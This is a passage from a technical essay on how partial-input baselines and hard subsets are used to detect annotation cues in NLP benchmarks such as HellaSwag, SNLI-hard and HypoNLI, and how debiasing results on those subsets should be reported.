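BERT soon scored 86.7%. In a follow-up paper, *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than earlier models had scored with the full input. Evidently, BERT could detect differences between the generated and real endings that the four small models couldn't.

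For the new dataset, HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used BERT as the filter and GPT to write the false endings. The better generator was essential, because with SWAG's generator, filtering never got BERT's accuracy below about 75%. On the finished HellaSwag, BERT-Large scored 47.3%, and every other model tested scored lower, down to 31.4% for a recurrent network with ELMo word vectors. Humans scored 95.6%. Here a filter built on one model did make the test hard for all the others. But none of them was stronger than BERT on this task, so the result is weak evidence about how stronger models would do.

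In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option from the options alone. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test items and tested on the other half. The model reached 87% on HellaSwag. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaner subset that other researchers had made, on which prompted models do worse without the context. The cleaning had therefore made the options easier for this baseline to tell apart.

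On the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, the trained model scored 51% without seeing the question or the image, compared with 10% for guessing. MMMU-Pro's builders had filtered it with prompted models, but training can find cues that prompting misses, as it did on VSI-Bench. Chandak and colleagues note that a single classifier gives only a lower bound on how well the correct option can be distinguished from the wrong ones, and that a model that sees the question might not use these cues.

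In the newest study, Ovcharov used 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, eight times in random order, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3% and GPT-5.6 51.5%. Most weaker models scored about what they would get by favouring certain answer positions, such as always answering A.

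By contrast, in a sample of 200 removed questions, eleven of the twelve other models tested scored between 52% and 79% from the options alone. This suggests that if Haiku can answer a question from its options, most other models probably can too, but Haiku's failure is only weak evidence that a stronger model would fail. These results come from one exam and one filter, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

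It is also unclear how many of GPT-5.6's successes come from shortcuts. The options are complete legal statements, so a model may be able to use legal knowledge to identify the true one. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models use strategies beyond shallow cues when they answer without the question. Some successes could also come from memorisation, since the exam has been public since 2024. When Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked for its wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost exactly in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so their training data may have included some of the questions. But they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone, and he found no evidence that memorisation explains the high scores. On a Swiss law exam whose options only refer to statements in the question, such as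 "i and iii", GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% without the question, slightly below chance.

*BenchMarker* (2026) flags questions that a majority of three language models can answer from the options alone. Using only one of the models gave similar results about which datasets have the most shortcuts, but added noise specific to that model. The majority vote reduces this noise, though it can't reveal cues that all three models miss.

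### The case for a narrow test

A defender of hard subsets could accept all of this and reply that a test for one cue doesn't need to detect others. SNLI-hard can be useful for showing that a model relies on hypothesis cues, even if it shows nothing about word overlap. Feng and colleagues themselves call partial-input baselines valuable sanity checks.

The reply is good as long as a subset's score responds to the cue the subset was built around, and there is some evidence that it does. On COPA, the gap between easy and hard scores disappeared when researchers balanced the cues in the training data. Scores on the *HypoNLI* subset rose when Liu and colleagues removed training items that contained the subset's patterns.

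It also requires stating clearly what the cue is, which is easier for a list of word patterns than for the errors of a trained classifier. Even a cue with a simple name can be ambiguous. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) tested debiased models on HANS and on "stress tests" for word overlap and negation, which add a distracting phrase to ordinary items. Debiasing helped less on the stress tests than on HANS. The stress tests were meant to make word overlap and negation misleading, but a model that used only hand-made features, including those two, didn't do much worse on them than on ordinary data. The added phrases may therefore confuse models in some other way, and a low score on the word-overlap test may have little to do with word overlap.

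## Judging a model or a debiasing method by the subset

A partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains cues a model could use, but not that a full-input model uses them. A low score on the hard subset suggests that the model does use them, though mislabeled or difficult items in the subset can also lower the score. A more direct test is to rewrite the part of the input that the baseline didn't see so that the correct answer changes, and check whether the full-input model changes its answer.

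### Rewritten premises

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this test on SNLI in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They start from a thought experiment in which a person learns a task from examples that lack the relevant context, and so has to rely on artifacts. Given complete examples, the same person may learn to do the task properly even though the artifacts are still there.

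Researchers trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 70% on the test set, and another on full pairs, which scored 91%. They then picked test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model with the full input had answered correctly, since these are the most likely to contain cues. For each item, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise to make a different label correct. For example, one hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. This contradicts the original premise, in which she is walking the ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment.

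They edited 50 items for each of the six possible label changes. The table shows the accuracy of full-input RoBERTa, which was not trained on edited items.

| Original label | Now entailment (%) | Now neutral (%) | Now contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa's average score is 73%. A model that kept predicting the original labels would score zero, and a bag-of-words model with the full input scored 16%, so RoBERTa must have used the premise on most of these items. Results were similar for 300 items from a related task, in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. The baseline for that task sees only the third sentence. Full-input RoBERTa scored about 75% on these items, and the bag-of-words model scored 24%.

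RoBERTa's 73% is well below its 91% on ordinary items. Ambiguous edits probably explain part of the difference. One author wrote the edits and the other labeled them without knowing the intended label. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 (1 is perfect), which with three equally common labels means they agreed on about 85% of the items. RoBERTa therefore falls about 12 points short of a careful human reader, and cues may account for much of that gap.

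RoBERTa's weakest result is on neutral items that became entailments, where it got 21 of 50 right. The paper's text describes accuracy as consistently above 70%, which isn't true of this cell. RoBERTa got 90% right on contradictions that became entailments, so it doesn't generally under-predict "entailment". It may predict "neutral" because of the extra details and motives typical of neutral hypotheses, even when the new premise supports them. It is also hard to write a premise that settles every such detail, so some edited premises may not quite entail their hypotheses.

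The experiment shows that RoBERTa can override a cue when the premise contradicts it, but leaves unclear how often it follows the cue on ordinary items, where cue and premise usually agree. The result is compatible with the finding in *Don't Learn, Ground* that RoBERTa did worse than chance on hard items when given an uninformative premise. A model that uses the premise, and relies on the hypothesis only when the premise is uninformative, would produce both results. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that full-input models might be ignoring the context, but does not prove it.

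### Two questions with the same options

Balepur and Rudinger ran a similar test on language models without writing new questions. They looked for pairs of existing multiple-choice questions in which each question's correct answer closely matched one of the other's wrong options. If "the rain" is the answer to one question and "the sun" to the other, both questions can have the same two options. An algorithm then selected the largest set of pairs in which no question appears twice. This produced a contrast set of 820 questions from 7,611 questions in six commonsense benchmarks.

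A model that ignores the question will prefer the same option both times, so it gets one question of each pair right and scores 50%. Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 models of the time, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma. Given only the options, these models often beat random guessing on the original benchmarks. Any model that ranked high because of this ability should have dropped in the ranking on the contrast set, but none dropped much. With the question included, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so only four and three pairs, respectively, changed order.

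Balepur and Rudinger take this as evidence that none of the models is a "choices-only cheater". The evidence is good as far as rankings go, but if all 12 models relied on the options to a similar degree, the order wouldn't change either. Accuracy on the contrast set is more informative about that possibility. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions properly and otherwise follows a fixed preference among the options, its expected accuracy is

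$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

A model that scored 80% would then be using the question on only about 60% of the items. The calculation is rough, because a model that doesn't know an answer may guess, which has the same effect on the score.

### Working out the missing question

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, from October 2025, disputes the assumption made so far in this discussion that success without the question is a bad sign. It tested 12 language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU (a benchmark of college-level knowledge) and Super GPQA (a graduate-level one). The models answered with and without the question, and with and without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations with the question, but in only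 15 without it. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone.

The researchers then read 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models had written about ARC options. Some used shallow cues, as when one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models also recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common, and tried to work out the question. Shallow cues were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers than behind right ones. When a model guessed the question and got the answer right, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When its answer was wrong, the figures were 9% and 13%.

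The models may succeed by recovering the question, but these percentages could also arise if the guessed question played no part in the choice. A model could pick an option because of a shallow cue and then make up a question to suit it. That question would often resemble the real one if the option happened to be correct, but rarely if it was wrong.

The researchers checked whether the written reasoning is informative. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the models mentioned planted cues, such as duplicate options, in their reasoning. Both checks make it less likely that the reasoning hides what the model does, but neither shows that the models guessed the question before choosing an answer. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, although none of the guesses repeated the original wording exactly.

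*BenchMarker*, from February 2026, turns the distinction into a rule. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet get only the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and guess the question. Another language model judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The rule flags an item as having a shortcut only if the models solve it from the options and the guessed question has a different meaning. In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model uses a shortcut if it picks the can because it is the only drink, but on this view it answers the real question if it picks the can because the question is probably about recycling.

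On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the rule lowers the share of items with a suspected shortcut from 83% to 6% by no longer counting items whose question was guessed correctly. The 6% is a rough estimate, since the judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items they checked, and labeling every item sound would have matched them on 64%.

The rule can also misclassify an item when the judge is correct. If the options repeat most of the question, a model may easily reconstruct the question but still answer by choosing the longest option, and the item would pass. On Ovcharov's legal exam, the rule could make the opposite error and flag an item because a model recognised the true statement without being able to reconstruct the question.

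*BenchMarker* also compared ten models' accuracy on flagged and unflagged items when the models saw the question. Average accuracy across 12 benchmarks was 73% on flagged items and 77% on unflagged ones. If the flagged cues had been inflating scores, we would expect the flagged items to be easier. Removing the flagged items didn't change the ranking of the ten models, but neither did removing the same number of items at random, so the ranking is not a sensitive test here.

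### What happens to items that a baseline solves

Most hard subsets discard every item that the baseline solves, however it does so. If TruthfulQA had 1,000 items, this would leave 170, while BenchMarker's rule would leave 940. Many of the 770 items that only BenchMarker's rule keeps may be good questions.

Whether discarding guessable items is a mistake depends on what the test is for. A test of factual knowledge can still serve its purpose when a model knows the subject well enough to guess the question. The filtered models did worse on the guessable WMDP-Bio questions, which suggests that this happens in practice. In a test of vision, however, if a model can work out from the question what the photograph must show, the item doesn't test whether the model can see. Likewise, an item doesn't test reading comprehension if the model can answer it without the passage.

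For knowledge tests, discarding every item the baseline solves also makes the remaining items less representative. Among questions of equal quality, a strong baseline solves mainly those on well-known subjects, so the subset contains a larger share of questions on obscure ones. Scores on the subset then fall partly because its questions are harder.

One solution is to keep the solved items and report accuracy separately for those where the baseline guessed the question and those where it didn't. Another is to repair them. *Test-Time Reasoners* describes a question asking which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle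 instead. This is only one example, but the repair keeps a question that a filter would have removed.

### Debiasing results on SNLI-hard

Researchers also use hard subsets to judge debiasing methods. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) tried two methods on InferSent, a model that turns the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors and then compares them. In the first, they added an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict the label from the hypothesis vector alone, and trained the encoder that produces that vector to make the adversary fail. In the second, they gave some training items a premise from a different item and penalised the model for still predicting the original label.

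Both methods lowered accuracy on SNLI-hard, from 68.0% to 66.3% with the adversary and to 55.6% with the swapped premises. The model trained with the adversary had learned hypothesis vectors that this particular adversary couldn't classify well, but the cues were still in them. When Belinkov and colleagues froze the model and trained a new classifier on those vectors, the classifier did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only baseline.

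Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, therefore used up to 20 adversaries at once. With $n$ adversaries, the training objective is

$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{adversaries}}\;\; (1-\lambda)\,L(y,\hat{y}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y,\hat{y}_i),$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction from both sentences, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction of adversary $i$ from the hypothesis vector, and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversaries matter. New classifiers trained on the frozen hypothesis vectors reached 66% without adversaries, 62% with one and 53% with 20. These were linear classifiers, however. In a test with ten linear adversaries, a linear classifier recovered only 56%, but a non-linear one recovered 66%, as much as if there had been no debiasing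 at all.

On SNLI-hard, one adversary raised accuracy by 1.1 points over the ordinary model ($p = 0.07$) and 20 adversaries raised it by 1.6 points ($p = 0.015$). (The paper's table gives 1.2 and 1.7.) Only the second gain is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that 20 adversaries are better than one, because both $p$-values are from comparisons with the ordinary model. The half-point difference between one and 20 adversaries is about 16 of the 3,261 hard items.

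With 20 adversaries, the average gain over 13 test sets is 2.5 points. Most of this comes from FN+ and SPR, which improved by 12.2 and 13.5 points and on which the ordinary model scored below 40%. Without these two, the average gain is 0.6 points.

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* changes the training data and leaves the model alone. The researchers trained GPT-2 to write new NLI items and used a stronger model to remove those whose labels looked wrong. They then measured how far each feature of the items departs from an even distribution over the three labels. If a feature $x$ occurs in $n$ items and a share $\hat{p}(l \mid x)$ of them has label $l$, the measure is

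$$z(x,l) = \frac{\hat{p}(l \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\,/\,n}}.$$

The dataset was built up in batches, and a new item was rejected if it had a feature with one of the highest scores for its label. The features include single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap with the premise, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. One version keeps all of SNLI and adds the filtered new items, and another filters SNLI as well.

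The table compares these results. Since 3,261 of SNLI's 9,824 test items are hard, we can calculate accuracy on the easy items from the full-test and hard-subset scores. "Product of experts" is another name for the bias product, which here uses a hypothesis-only model.

| Model and method | SNLI (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, Belinkov and colleagues | 84.2 | 92.3 | 68.0 | 24.2 |
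| with one adversary | 83.6 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 25.9 |
| with swapped premises | 78.3 | 89.6 | 55.6 | 34.0 |
| InferSent, Stacey and colleagues | 83.3 | 92.0 | 65.7 | 26.3 |
| with one adversary | 83.5 | 91.7 | 66.9 | 24.8 |
| with 20 adversaries | 84.1 | 92.4 | 67.4 | 25.0 |
| BERT, *Generating Data* | 90.5 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 15.1 |
| with new items added | 90.7 | 95.1 | 81.8 | 13.3 |
| with new items added and SNLI filtered | 88.1 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 7.9 |
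| with product of experts | 90.3 | 93.9 | 82.9 | 11.0 |
| with filtered data and product of experts | 87.7 | 89.2 | 84.5 | 4.7 |

The two ordinary InferSent models differ by 2.3 points on the hard subset, which is more than the gain from using 20 adversaries. The best model trained with adversaries scores slightly below the ordinary model in the earlier paper. A hard-subset score is therefore only informative when compared with a baseline that the same researchers trained in the same way.

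Adding new items to SNLI raised BERT's hard score by 1.4 points with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Adding the items and also filtering SNLI raised it by 2.5 points but lowered easy accuracy by nearly 5, so BERT got about 80 more hard items right and about 310 fewer easy ones. Combining the filtered data with product of experts reduces the gap between easy and hard accuracy to less than a third of its original size, again more because easy accuracy falls than because hard accuracy rises.

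On MultiNLI, adding new items raised BERT's score from 75.9% to 78.6% on the matched hard test set and from 75.8% to 78.5% on the mismatched one, while its scores on the full test sets rose by 1.0 and 0.6 points. Stronger models gained less. On the matched hard development set, RoBERTa-large gained 0.3 points and ALBERT-xxlarge gained nothing. All of these models are from 2020 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of whether today's models would benefit.

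*Generating Data* also quotes an extreme case from earlier work. A variant of the bias product scored 79.2% on the matched MultiNLI-hard set and 79.5% on the whole matched test set. About 55% of that set is easy, so the variant's easy-hard gap is only about half a point. This small gap overstates the method's success, because it comes mostly from lower accuracy on the easy examples. Ordinary BERT scored 84.1% on the whole set, and the variant's score was 3 points higher than BERT's on the hard examples but about 11 points lower on the easy ones.

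### The same cue in training, selection and testing

Debiasing studies often use the same cue to change the training, choose between trained models and test the result. *Generating Data*, for example, used a hypothesis-only BERT to help filter its data, developed its method with the hard MultiNLI development sets, and tested it on hard subsets built from the errors of another hypothesis-only model. The test items are new, so the gain is real, but it shows only that the method works against the cue it was designed for, not that the model has become better at inference in general.

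One experiment in *HypoNLI* is more circular, because the same kind of word patterns guided the training and defined the easy and hard test items. Liu and colleagues trained InferSent with adversaries that learned to predict labels from hypotheses, and they used their list of patterns to weight the training items. Items without any of the patterns counted for more when the model learned the NLI task, and items with a pattern counted for more when the adversaries learned theirs. During training, they raised the weights whenever the easy-hard gap on SNLI's development set was at least 15 points.

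The gap between easy and hard items on the test set fell from 38.3 to 10.9 points. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 67.3% on the hard items and fell from 97.2% to 78.2% on the easy ones. On items in neither subset, it barely changed, from 82.7% to 82.1% by calculation. The debiased model did worse on items whose patterns point to the correct label than on items without a clear pattern. It seems to have overcorrected, either by learning to discount the patterns or by learning too little from the items that contain them.

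A model can raise its hard score without understanding the premise by avoiding the labels that patterns suggest, because the patterns in hard items point to wrong labels. Suppose the patterns in each hard item point to a single wrong label. A model that never gives that label and guesses between the other two would score 50% on the hard subset, against 33% for blind guessing. It would also score zero on the easy subset, where the patterns point to the correct label, so anyone who reads both scores will notice the problem.

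### When the gap closes and accuracy falls

A simpler experiment in *HypoNLI* shows how far the gap and the hard score can disagree. Liu and colleagues removed every training item that contained a pattern more reliable than a threshold $\lambda$, balanced the labels and retrained three models. The strictest threshold, $\lambda = 0.5$, leaves about 22,000 of SNLI's 550,000 training items, or 4%. For each threshold they also trained on a random sample of the original data with the same size and label mix. The table gives the results for ESIM, with the gaps calculated from the other columns.

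| Training data | Share of SNLI (%) | Full (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 | 29.4 |
| Patterns removed, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 67.4 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 67.4 | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 | 29.4 |
| Patterns removed, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 43.8 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Random sample | 43.8 | 85.9 | 97.2 | 64.2 | 33.0 |
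| Patterns removed, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 19.8 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 63.6 | 15.8 |
| Random sample | 19.8 | 83.6 | 96.6 | 62.2 | 34.4 |
| Patterns removed, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 4.0 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 8.7 |
| Random sample | 4.0 | 76.8 | 94.6 | 48.9 | 45.7 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the gap between easy and hard items shrinks from 29.4 to 7.7 points according to the paper, or to 8.7 if we subtract its two accuracies. But ESIM's accuracy on the hard items, which debiasing was supposed to help with, falls from 68.2% to 53.8%. The gap narrows only because accuracy on the easy items falls much more.

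The random sample separates the effect of having less data from the effect of removing the patterns. Cutting the data to 4% at random lowers hard accuracy by 19.3 points, to 48.9%. Choosing the 4% so that it contains no patterns raises hard accuracy by 4.9 points, to 53.8%. Removing the patterns therefore seems to help on hard items, although 4.9 points is only 16 of the 327 items and close to the margin of error. On easy items, the random cut lowers accuracy by 3 points, and removing the patterns lowers it by another 32. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is 37 points smaller than with the random sample, and 32 of those points come from lower easy accuracy.

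Accuracy also falls on the items outside both subsets. By calculation, ESIM gets about 74% of them right after training on the random sample and 66% after training on the sample without patterns. Removing every item with even a mildly reliable pattern must also remove many ordinary examples of inference. Gururangan and colleagues worried about this in 2018, since a model still needs to learn that a dog is an animal. Liu and colleagues accept that this can happen at $\lambda = 0.5$, but argue that milder filtering mostly removes longer phrases typical of the crowdworkers' writing.

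Milder filtering looks better. With $\lambda = 0.8$, ESIM gets 70.9% of the hard items right, 2.7 points more than with all the training data and 3.0 more than with the random sample. Its accuracy on the full set falls by 1.4 points, and training on the random sample lowers it by half as much. InferSent and DAM do best on the hard items with $\lambda = 0.7$, gaining 2.6 and 1.0 points over training on everything. These gains are small for a subset of 327 items, but all three models improve.

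A researcher who wanted the smallest gap would choose $\lambda = 0.5$. That model has the lowest accuracy in the table except on the hard subset, where only the random sample of the same size is worse. A researcher who wanted the highest hard accuracy would choose $\lambda = 0.8$, and one who wanted the highest full accuracy wouldn't remove anything.

### What to report with a debiasing claim

A paper that reports the gap between easy and hard accuracy should always report both accuracies too. A model that guesses at random on every item has no gap. The two accuracies show whether the gap closed because the model got better at hard items or worse at easy ones.

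Full accuracy belongs next to hard and easy accuracy, because the two subsets don't always cover the whole test set. In *HypoNLI*'s split of SNLI, nearly 80% of the items are in neither subset. When the subsets do cover everything, as with fastText's split, full accuracy shows how the gains and losses balance. Stacey and colleagues list a product-of-experts model that gained 4.2 points on SNLI-hard but lost 3.9 on SNLI. Its easy accuracy must have fallen by about 8 points, so it lost nearly four easy items for every hard item it gained.

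Any method that changes the amount of training data needs a control of the same size. For a method that removes items, the control is a random sample, as in *HypoNLI*. For a method that adds items, it should include as many new items, but without the filter against cues. In *Generating Data*, the version that keeps all of SNLI has 1.14 million training items instead of 549,000, so some of its gain could come from having more data. However, the researchers note that their generator reproduces SNLI's cues when unconstrained, which makes it less likely that unfiltered items would have helped as much.

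The method should also be tested with a cue that was not used to train or choose the model. For the *HypoNLI* experiments, reporting scores on fastText's hard subset would have been a modest first step, since fastText picks up some cues that the pattern list misses. HANS, which targets word overlap, would be a stronger test for a method that works only on hypotheses.

Even HANS isn't always independent of the training. In *Generating Data*, filtering MultiNLI raised BERT's HANS score from 54.4% to 67.7%, but the filter used word overlap as one of its features. The average on a broader collection of adversarial tests rose from 71.2% to 75.4%. The gains were uneven, as accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of logical inference but only from 69.2% to 69.3% on the stress tests.
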